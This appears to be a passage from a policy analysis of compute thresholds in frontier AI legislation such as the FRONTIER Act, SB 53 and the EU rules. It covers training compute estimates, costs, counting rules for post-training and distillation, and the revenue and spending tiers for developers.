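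Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10²⁶. Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10²⁶, a figure Epoch AI grades as high-precision. Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but that estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true total was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, and some of these could also be above 10²⁶.

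In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, so no publicly known model exceeds 10²⁷. This is a little surprising, because Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok-3, it would have passed 10²⁷ around August 2025 and reached about 8 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly or companies have kept larger ones secret, and the public data don't show which.

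The same gap makes it hard to check forecasts. The projection mentioned in the first section comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It was the middle of three scenarios:

| Models above 10²⁶ | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | About 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive scenario | About 80 | 528 |

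The median scenario also had 10 such models by 2026, while the public record shows two or three. This gap doesn't clearly show that the forecast was wrong, because it was meant to include models whose compute outsiders would have to estimate, and nobody has published estimates for many recent models. But the median scenario's assumption that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year looks too high so far, because Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer in 2025 than in 2024.

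Better evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. According to IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in some cases much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback.

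Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above 10²⁶. If they are, Anthropic would count as a frontier developer under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because one model above the threshold is enough. But most of its 2026 models would not be frontier models, so the duties attached to releasing a frontier model wouldn't apply to them. If instead every Claude model is below 10²⁶, neither law's definition would cover Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies.

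McCandlish's statement covers only one company, and probably not a typical one. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though the company can't see their data. Other leading developers may have many more models above 10²⁶. Still, the statement is the first direct sign from a leading developer that the forecasts for this threshold may be too high. The forecasters expected companies to improve performance largely by using more compute, but McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

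The legal count may also differ from Epoch AI's. The forecast counts a base model and the versions later developed from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. A law that requires a new report for each substantially changed version could produce many more reports than there are models in Epoch AI's count.

### What a training run costs at each threshold

Dollar figures give a better sense of who could reach each threshold. Dividing the threshold by the number of useful operations a chip performs in an hour gives the chip-hours required, and multiplying that by the hourly rent per chip gives the cost.

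Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. This is roughly an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. In an hour it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, so each dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷. Then

10²⁶ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ $139 million.

The cost of reaching a threshold is proportional to its size, so 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. The executive order's 10²³ threshold for biological models comes to about $140,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

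These figures depend on the chip. Nvidia's later B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same numerical precision, so a developer might get 10¹⁵ useful operations per second from it. Rental prices vary a good deal with the contract, but at an assumed $3 an hour, all three costs would fall by 40%. Training on the B200 is cheaper than on the earlier chip as long as the B200 rents for less than $5 an hour.

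| Threshold | Cost with the older chip at $2 an hour | Cost with the newer chip at $3 an hour | Publicly known models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | $8 million | 33 by mid-2025, and up to 22 more |
| 10²⁶ | $139 million | $83 million | 2 or 3 |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | $830 million | None |

Some evidence suggests that the older-chip figures are about right for their time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimates that the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which at $2 an hour comes to $50 million. But an approximate cost allows only a rough estimate of compute. Anthropic made a similar comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI could conclude from it only that the total was between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a range that runs from just above the European threshold to the American one.

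Small changes in the price of compute can also change which models a law covers if the law has a cost condition, like the $100 million minimum in California's SB 1047. *Legal Considerations* explains that this condition made no difference at first, because any training run above 10²⁶ operations then cost more than $100 million. At the newer-chip price in the table, a developer could use up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations before spending $100 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained with between 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

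These figures cover only the rental of chips for one successful training run. They leave out salaries, data, failed runs and the many smaller experiments beforehand, so a company that can pay $14 million for computing can't necessarily produce a good model with 10²⁵ operations. They also don't show how large a run a company could afford. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July through September 2026, or about $109 million a day. At the older price, a run of 10²⁶ would cost a little over a day of that spending, and one of 10²⁷ about thirteen days.

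Hardware isn't the obstacle either. The largest known AI data center, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If Anthropic used all of it for a single training run at 40% utilization, the run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about four days and 10²⁷ in about six weeks.

Anthropic has therefore stayed below 10²⁶ for most of its models by choice, presumably because it had better uses for its computing power, such as experiments and serving customers. This makes the threshold a less reliable sign of which companies are at the frontier than it seemed in 2023, when it was natural to assume that a company with a much larger budget would spend it on a much larger training run.

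### The two errors a number can make

A compute threshold can cover models that pose no serious danger, which lawyers call overinclusion. It can also miss dangerous ones, which they call underinclusion. Lowering the threshold reduces underinclusion but increases overinclusion, and raising it does the opposite. As long as compute is only loosely correlated with danger, no threshold can eliminate both.

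The two errors grow at different rates because developers train many small models and few large ones. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover 2 models from 2 developers, while 10²⁵ would cover 33 models from 12 developers. At 10²³, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models. Each lower threshold therefore adds a larger group of models, and presumably a smaller share of them are dangerous.

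Some of the models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are poor candidates for regulation today. Inflection-2, from 2023, and Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, are both at the bottom of the range, and Inflection-2 is now far behind the frontier. The threshold doesn't account for a model's age, so a new model with the same training compute as Inflection-2 would be above 10²⁵ even if its abilities were commonplace. This is part of the investor David Sacks's objection to a 10²⁵ threshold in a draft bill, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

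McCandlish's statement is the strongest evidence so far that a 10²⁶ threshold misses models that advanced the frontier, which the law is supposed to cover. McCandlish also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. The company has an interest in the law, but it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

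A threshold of 10²⁵ would still miss some models. *Beyond Training* suggests that heavy use of inference compute might cut the training compute a capability requires from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. That won't hold for every capability, but if it holds for a dangerous one, Congress would have to set the threshold below 10²⁵ to cover it, and would then be regulating hundreds of models in order to cover a few.

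How low to set the threshold depends largely on the cost of complying with the law. As a rough example, suppose Congress lowered it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, which added 31 models, as on Epoch AI's list, and compliance cost $1 million per model. Suppose also that if one of the added models was going to cause a $1 billion disaster, the law would prevent it. The change would cost $31 million, so it would be worth making if the chance of such a disaster was above 3.1%. If compliance cost $10 million per model, the chance would have to be above 31%.

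The dollar amounts are invented, except for the $1 billion, which is the amount of property damage at which a risk starts to count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act. The threshold should be lower if the disaster would be larger, and higher if the law would only sometimes work. The calculation also treats each model as a separate expense, although a company with five models can reuse much of its work. Still, it suggests that the right threshold for requiring a short report could be well below the right one for requiring approval before release.

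Researchers who design international agreements on AI already tend to separate the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which give numbers. Two of these, by Miotti and by Aguirre, would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ operations and prohibit training above 10²⁷. A third, by Scher, would require monitoring or licensing from 10²² and prohibit training from 10²⁴. The fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10²⁵ and gives no lower number. The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on both thresholds, which suggests that the technical evidence settles little. But all three that give a number for licensing or monitoring put it at 10²⁵ or below, while the FRONTIER Act would not require a report until 10²⁶.

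A threshold of 10²⁷ makes the most sense for a very heavy legal duty. If it were the only threshold in a disclosure law, the law would cover no publicly known model, and a company could apparently build a frontier model without using close to that much compute.

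## Deciding which computing counts toward the total

The company in the first section used 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, 4% short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Whether the Act covers the company depends on what other computing counts. Further training after release, generating text for the model to learn from, and a common method of saving memory could each take the total past the threshold.

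### The FRONTIER Act's counting clause

The U.S. House bill counts the computing used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples.

Suppose the company releases its model, which has no duties attached, and six months later gives it reinforcement learning worth 5% of the original compute. The new total is

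9.6 × 10²⁵ + 0.05 × (9.6 × 10²⁵) = 1.008 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The updated model is a frontier model, and the company is now a frontier developer. It probably became one on the day it started the reinforcement learning, because the Act covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. The running total would pass 10²⁶ about five-sixths of the way through the reinforcement learning. Ten updates of 0.5% each would have the same effect as one of 5%, so a company near the threshold has to keep a running total for as long as it trains the model.

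The total is harder to determine when a company makes several versions of one base model. If the company makes a coding version and an office version, and uses 3% more compute on each, each version comes to 9.89 × 10²⁵, but counting both additions together would bring the total to 1.018 × 10²⁶. The Act applies its definition of a frontier model to each model individually, which favors separate totals. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, which may favor a single total.

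The phrase "substantial modification" causes a different problem. The Act defines it elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that calls for a new risk assessment. But releasing weights takes no training compute. The definition also applies only to frontier models, while the counting clause is meant to establish whether a model is one. California's SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, has almost the same clause but refers to "other material modifications", which it doesn't define. The federal drafters had already used "material modification" for changes to a company's safety plan, which may be why they changed the word.

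This matters little for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since the clause names both, but it could matter for other techniques, such as merging the weights of two models. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds to the confusion because it omits the two named techniques and counts only "any subsequent substantial modification". A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, but that instruction concerns changes to existing frontier models. Congress could more easily amend the clause.

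### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

An extra 5% is modest by 2026 standards but would have been a lot two years earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the long first stage called pretraining, at 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

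In January 2026, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training had driven 18 months of improvement. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same shift toward post-training and notes that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times more pretraining, was quietly retired.

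Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has devoted a larger share of compute to post-training than most developers. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that post-training had taken more compute than pretraining the base model. For its successor Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) put Cursor's own training at 85% of the total compute. Research on the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning has used much smaller models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the ideal share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million.

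The table shows how large a pretraining run could be at each of these shares before the total exceeded 10²⁶.

| Model | Share of training after pretraining | Largest pretraining run under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 0.2%, in chip-hours | 9.98 × 10²⁵ |
| Experimental model, 50 million parameters | About 20% | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Experimental model, 680 million parameters | About 28% | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
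| Composer 1.5 | More than 50% | Less than 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

A law that counted only pretraining would therefore miss more than five-sixths of the computing used to train a model like Composer 2.5. But measuring by spending or chip-hours can exaggerate reinforcement learning's share of the computing, because chips do fewer useful operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At 25% and 10%, a company that spent equal amounts on the two would perform only about 29% of its operations in reinforcement learning.

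Reinforcement learning compute also needs a counting rule. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides this compute into generating attempts at a task, updating the model, and running whatever scores the attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Excluding scoring, generation is a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every attempt, and 57% if it generates four attempts for each one it trains on. The FRONTIER Act refers to "computing" for reinforcement learning, which is broad enough to include all three, but a developer close to the threshold would still be tempted to count only the model updates.

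### Building on another company's model

Composer 2.5 also shows why it matters who did the computing. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify) made by Moonshot AI in Beijing. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the base model took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ in all. That is well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but Cursor's next model may not be. The company is training it from scratch with ten times the total compute, or about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the same assumption.

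The Act doesn't make clear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must include the original developer's compute. The counting clause includes "the original training run" without specifying whose, and then refers to modifications by "the developer".

If the original model's compute counts, very small projects could be covered. Suppose a university laboratory downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with 10²⁰ more. The fine-tuning takes one H100 about three days and costs about $139 at $2 an hour. The fine-tuned model's total would exceed 10²⁶ operations, so the laboratory might be a frontier developer.

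If only a company's own compute counts, a large project could avoid the threshold. A company could download a model that another company trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then use another 9 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning. Neither company would have used more than 10²⁶ operations, although the finished model took 1.8 × 10²⁶.

The Act's definition of a frontier developer fits the second reading better, since it covers an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. SB 53 fits that reading better still, because it counts the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", words that the federal bill left out. Adding them to the bill would protect the laboratory but leave the gap for the large project.

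Under a European Commission rule, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for the modified version, as its provider, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 3.2 × 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations when the original is a systemic-risk model, and about 3.3 × 10²² otherwise.

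The Commission chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would be stricter for people who modify large models. In most cases, modifiers are responsible only for the modification, so they would document their own changes and data. For a systemic-risk model, they also have to assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

In the two examples above, the European rule would exempt the laboratory and cover the company that doubled the compute. When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few companies to meet the test, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. By Handy AI's figure, Cursor used more than five times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot used on the original model. Ten months after the guidelines came out, Cursor clearly meets the test if it offers the model in Europe.

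But a compute fraction is a poor guide to some dangerous changes. *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, and this can take far less than a third of the original compute. One alternative is a separate limit on post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a treaty proposal by Scher that would prohibit more than 10²³ operations of post-training, a tenth of its limit for total training. A domestic law could use a separate post-training threshold to trigger a report, and would then not need to specify whose total includes the base model's compute.

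### Training on another model's outputs

A company can also benefit from a large model without using its weights, by training a smaller model on its answers (distillation). The smaller model is not a modified version of the larger one, so the FRONTIER Act's clause gives no apparent basis for counting the compute used to train the larger model. The European Commission explicitly excludes that compute.

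Generating the answers used to train a distilled model takes very little compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Assuming 5,000 generated tokens per exchange and 100 billion parameters used per token, generating them would have taken about 1.3 × 10²² operations, around one eight-thousandth of the American threshold. Counting this compute toward a distilled model's total would therefore rarely bring the model under the law.

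Counting the large model's full training compute would cover many more developers, probably too many. The web is full of AI-written text, so almost any new language model learns something from older ones. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, which could come from deliberate distillation or just from web text. A law would need a test for how much imitation is enough to count the large model's compute. For now, companies that distill keep their low totals, and a developer just above the threshold may face a competitor that has no duties even though its model has similar abilities.

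### Synthetic data and experiments

Developers often use a model to write practice problems, explanations or other synthetic data for training. The FRONTIER Act has no rule for the computing used to generate this data. One could argue that this computing is "for" the original training run, or that the run begins only when the model starts learning from the data.

The difference is large enough to decide a case. If the company at 9.6 × 10²⁵ used a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, that took

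2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which would bring its total to 1.04 × 10²⁶.

In Europe, a developer checking whether its model poses systemic risk must count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including samples it throws away. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although few would want to help their competitors that much.

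Failed runs and experiments use more compute than the synthetic data in this example. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

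The FRONTIER Act refers to "the original training run" in the singular, so separate experiments probably don't count. The European rule also excludes experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something. Including all research computing would make the threshold much stricter. At a company like OpenAI, a threshold of 10²⁶ for all computing might work like a threshold somewhat above 10²⁵ for the final run alone. The company would also have to divide the computing used in shared experiments among its models.

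A company that abandons a training run may be a frontier developer even though it has no frontier model to report on. For example, a company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and gives up after 3 × 10²⁵ has "initiated the training of" what would have been a frontier model. The Act has no provision for ending its status as a frontier developer.

### Compute used to answer questions

The counting clause covers compute used to train or change a model, so it excludes inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify heavy inference as one of four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model. Unlike the others, heavy inference requires no additional training.

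For models already above 10²⁶ operations, the Act's definition of "substantial modification" may partly help. A new mode that lets a frontier model work on a problem for days could count as a new feature that requires a risk assessment, and the developer would then have to publish an updated report. Adding the same mode to a model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations would trigger neither requirement, because that model is below the threshold.

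A company might answer a customer's question today and train a model on that answer next month, so computing done to serve customers can also produce training data. The Act doesn't address whether this computing counts toward the model's total, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could have a great deal of it. Excluding it seems more practical, since the company would otherwise have to work out which past answers contributed to which model.

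### Who measures the total

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on developers' own measurements of compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

Under the EU's rules, a developer should estimate its total before the main training run and keep monitoring it afterwards. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and give the estimate to two significant figures along with the method. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, doesn't require a compute figure in its transparency report or registration statement. Its outside auditors can see the records they reasonably need, but only companies the Act already treats as large frontier developers have to hire them, so a company that wrongly puts its total below 10²⁶ would have no auditor to correct it.

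A regulator with access to company records could estimate the total from the chips and again from the model's design, then compare the results. Erben, Negele and colleagues discuss this kind of cross-check, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service.

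The two estimates can differ for innocent reasons. During training, a developer can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. Our example company would then have performed 1.28 × 10²⁶ operations, while its design-based estimate would stay at 9.6 × 10²⁵. The European rule excludes this repeated work, but the FRONTIER Act has no such exception, so a literal count would include it. Two companies with identical models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one had chips with more memory.

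Cloud companies could supply independent records. *Beyond Training* describes proposals to have these companies verify customers' identities and keep records of large computing jobs. An invoice shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily how efficiently the customer used them or for which model. Developers that own their data centers have no such outside record.

Estimates made without access to any of these records are very rough. Denain and Wu's 90% range for the cost of training Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, runs from $5 million to $51 million. Epoch AI's benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an estimate of exactly 10²⁶ had an error of that size, the true total would be either 4.5 × 10²⁵ or 2.2 × 10²⁶. Congress could get better figures by requiring any developer above, say, 5 × 10²⁵ to file its estimate and method confidentially,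 with no other duties.

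## Setting company-size tests, and what developers of each size would owe

If a bill tied its audits to a compute threshold alone, a start-up that spent most of its money on one model would owe the same audits as a trillion-dollar company that used the same amount of compute on one of its smaller models. Renting the chips for 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $83 million to $139 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. Drafters therefore add a second test, in dollars. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, explained in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

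### Revenue tests in the June draft and in state law

The draft that became the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), measured company size by revenue alone. A company that had trained a frontier model, or begun to, would have counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and as a large frontier developer if they had more than $500 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a large developer would have had to hire a licensed verification organization within a year of enactment and again every six months.

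The $500 million figure matches state law. California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its heavier duties to frontier developers with revenue above that amount, again including affiliates' revenue and measuring it over the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, has the same test. Illinois uses the same scope and definitions as both, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

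New York's original law defined large developers by their computing costs, which had to exceed $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, a few months before the federal drafters added spending to their own test.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
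|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a frontier developer "large" | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | The same | The same |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Large developers file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

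In California and New York, only large developers can receive these penalties, although smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report safety incidents.

A revenue test can miss an AI laboratory that lives on investors' money for years. Suppose a laboratory raises $2 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells nothing. Under the June draft it would not be a frontier developer, so it would have no duty to publish a report or to tell anyone if a thief copied the model. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, at $32 billion while it had no product on sale, although outsiders don't know how much compute it has used. The state laws leave a smaller gap because their basic duties apply regardless of revenue.

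California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The aim is sensible, but a laboratory with $2 billion isn't small and may not be behind the frontier. The legislature also conceded that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

A test based on the previous calendar year is also slow to register growth. A company whose first product became popular in February would not count as large until the following January, and it might release two more models before then.

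### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The July bill removed the $50 million floor from the definition of a frontier developer and added a spending condition to the tiers with heavier duties. Developers in each tier also owe the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size test, with affiliates, over the past 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model; report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
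| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million, and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months; registration and a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion, and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by an independent verification organization, which must report at least every six months |

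The revenue figures are three-year totals, so $50 million works out at about $16.7 million a year, a thirtieth of what California requires for its large tier. Almost any company with a serious product would meet that condition, so the spending condition would mostly determine how companies are classified. The spending threshold is high. A company could rent the chips for seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations, at $139 million each, and remain below $1 billion if it spent little on anything else.

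The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines AI development spending as costs paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for them. This rule can determine whether a company meets the size test. Suppose a company spends $25 million a month, or $900 million over 36 months, and then buys $150 million of chips for training. Under the bill, the whole purchase counts when the company pays for it, so the total is $1.05 billion. If the company could instead spread the cost over five years, as it might in its published accounts, at most $90 million would count in any 36-month period, and the total would not exceed $990 million.

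The definition covers spending on any kind of AI, so a carmaker's work on self-driving would count toward the total if the carmaker also trained a frontier model. It excludes the cost of serving customers, so companies that use the same chips for this and for development would have to divide the cost of those chips, as they would under Ball's model statute. It also includes security and evaluation, so a developer spending just under $1 billion could move itself into a tier with heavier requirements by testing its models more thoroughly. Excluding security and evaluation would be an easy amendment.

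The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, while SB 53 covers companies that control one another "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". Under a literal reading of the Act, a parent that owns a laboratory directly, with no holding company in between, might not be its affiliate, and the laboratory could leave the parent's revenue and spending out of its totals. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, but restoring California's wording would settle the question. The Act also doesn't define control, so it is unclear whether a cloud company with a large minority stake in a laboratory is an affiliate.

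### What each tier involves in practice

A base-tier developer has no regular filings to make. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a report giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. The report must also cover assessments of catastrophic risk "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue". But only large developers have to write a framework, so a start-up that has none, and has assessed nothing, could apparently leave that part empty. California law explicitly requires summaries of risk assessments only from large developers, and just the basic facts from smaller ones.

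Incident reporting is the more demanding of the two base duties. In California, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer has 15 days to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, any unauthorized access to the weights counts, and the developer has 72 hours to report after it has good reason to believe the incident happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. To meet these deadlines, a small company would need someone on call who knows the rule.

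A large developer has about seven scheduled tasks a year: one review of its framework, one audit, four summaries of internal risks and one renewal of its registration. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the developer must not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If the developer is privately held, its registration must name everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years.

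A very large developer must still undergo the yearly audit, which checks whether it followed its own framework. The verification organization separately judges whether the framework and the company's conduct are good enough. After each of the organization's reports, the developer has 14 days to tell the organization what it will fix and 30 days to report to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted version. The organization issues at least two reports a year, so these requirements add six or more tasks annually. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

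Penalties barely change between tiers, and the maximum of $1 million per violation per day applies to all three. Failing to register costs a large developer only $10,000 a day. A developer of any size that defies an emergency order faces up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

For a small developer, this is harsher than state law. At up to $1 million a day, a start-up with $12 million in annual revenue that failed to publish its report could lose a year's revenue in 12 days, while a company with $320 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two minutes. The Attorney General could ask for far less than the maximum, but the penalty clause doesn't tie the amount to the size of the company or the seriousness of the violation. Under SB 53, the amount depends on severity. Adding a similar provision, or a lower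 cap for the base tier, would fit the sponsors' stated aim of treating developers differently.

### Five companies

All five companies in this table are invented, and each has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | Revenue, last calendar year | AI development spending, 36 months | June draft | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
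| Start-up | $20 million | $12 million | $300 million | Not covered | Base | Base |
| Laboratory with almost no sales | $4 million | $3 million | $2 billion | Not covered | Base | Base |
| Growing developer | $90 million | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Frontier developer | Large | Base |
| Established software company | $30 billion | $10 billion | $700 million | Large | Base | Large |
| Technology giant | $900 billion | $320 billion | $150 billion | Large | Very large | Large |

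The June draft missed the laboratory, and the FRONTIER Act covers it only in part. The laboratory now has to publish a report when it releases the model and has to disclose incidents. It has spent twice the amount required for the large tier, but a large developer must also meet the revenue condition, and the laboratory is $46 million short. It therefore needs no framework or auditor. If it only ever uses the model internally, it has nothing to publish and doesn't have to file the summaries of internal risk that a large developer would.

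Joining the conditions with "or" would bring the laboratory into the large tier, but it would also put the software company in the top tier because of its $30 billion in revenue, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Dropping the revenue condition works better, because a test based on spending alone would move the laboratory to the large tier and leave the other four where they are.

The revenue condition seems to serve little purpose at that level, since no company that has spent $1 billion on AI is small in the ordinary sense. A laboratory without customers exposes fewer people to some risks from its models, but theft of a model or an accident during internal use could harm just as many. The quarterly summaries exist to address accidents during internal use.

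The software company, by contrast, has to publish a framework under California law but wouldn't under the FRONTIER Act, because its $700 million in spending is below the Act's threshold. If the Act displaced SB 53, as its sponsors intend, the company would have fewer duties than it has now, despite its $10 billion in annual revenue. That may well be the right result for a company that trained one model and does little else in frontier AI, though the sponsors have presented the bill as focusing on the largest developers. The growing developer would have more duties, going from California's basic requirements to a framework, an audit and a federal registration.

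### What compliance would cost

There is little evidence on what compliance would cost. Neither the bill nor the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes a cost estimate for any tier. Much of the commentary on the state laws comes from law firms and consultancies such as KPMG, which advise companies on compliance and have little reason to understate the burden. Actual prices for outside audits of frontier developers should become known once the Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028.

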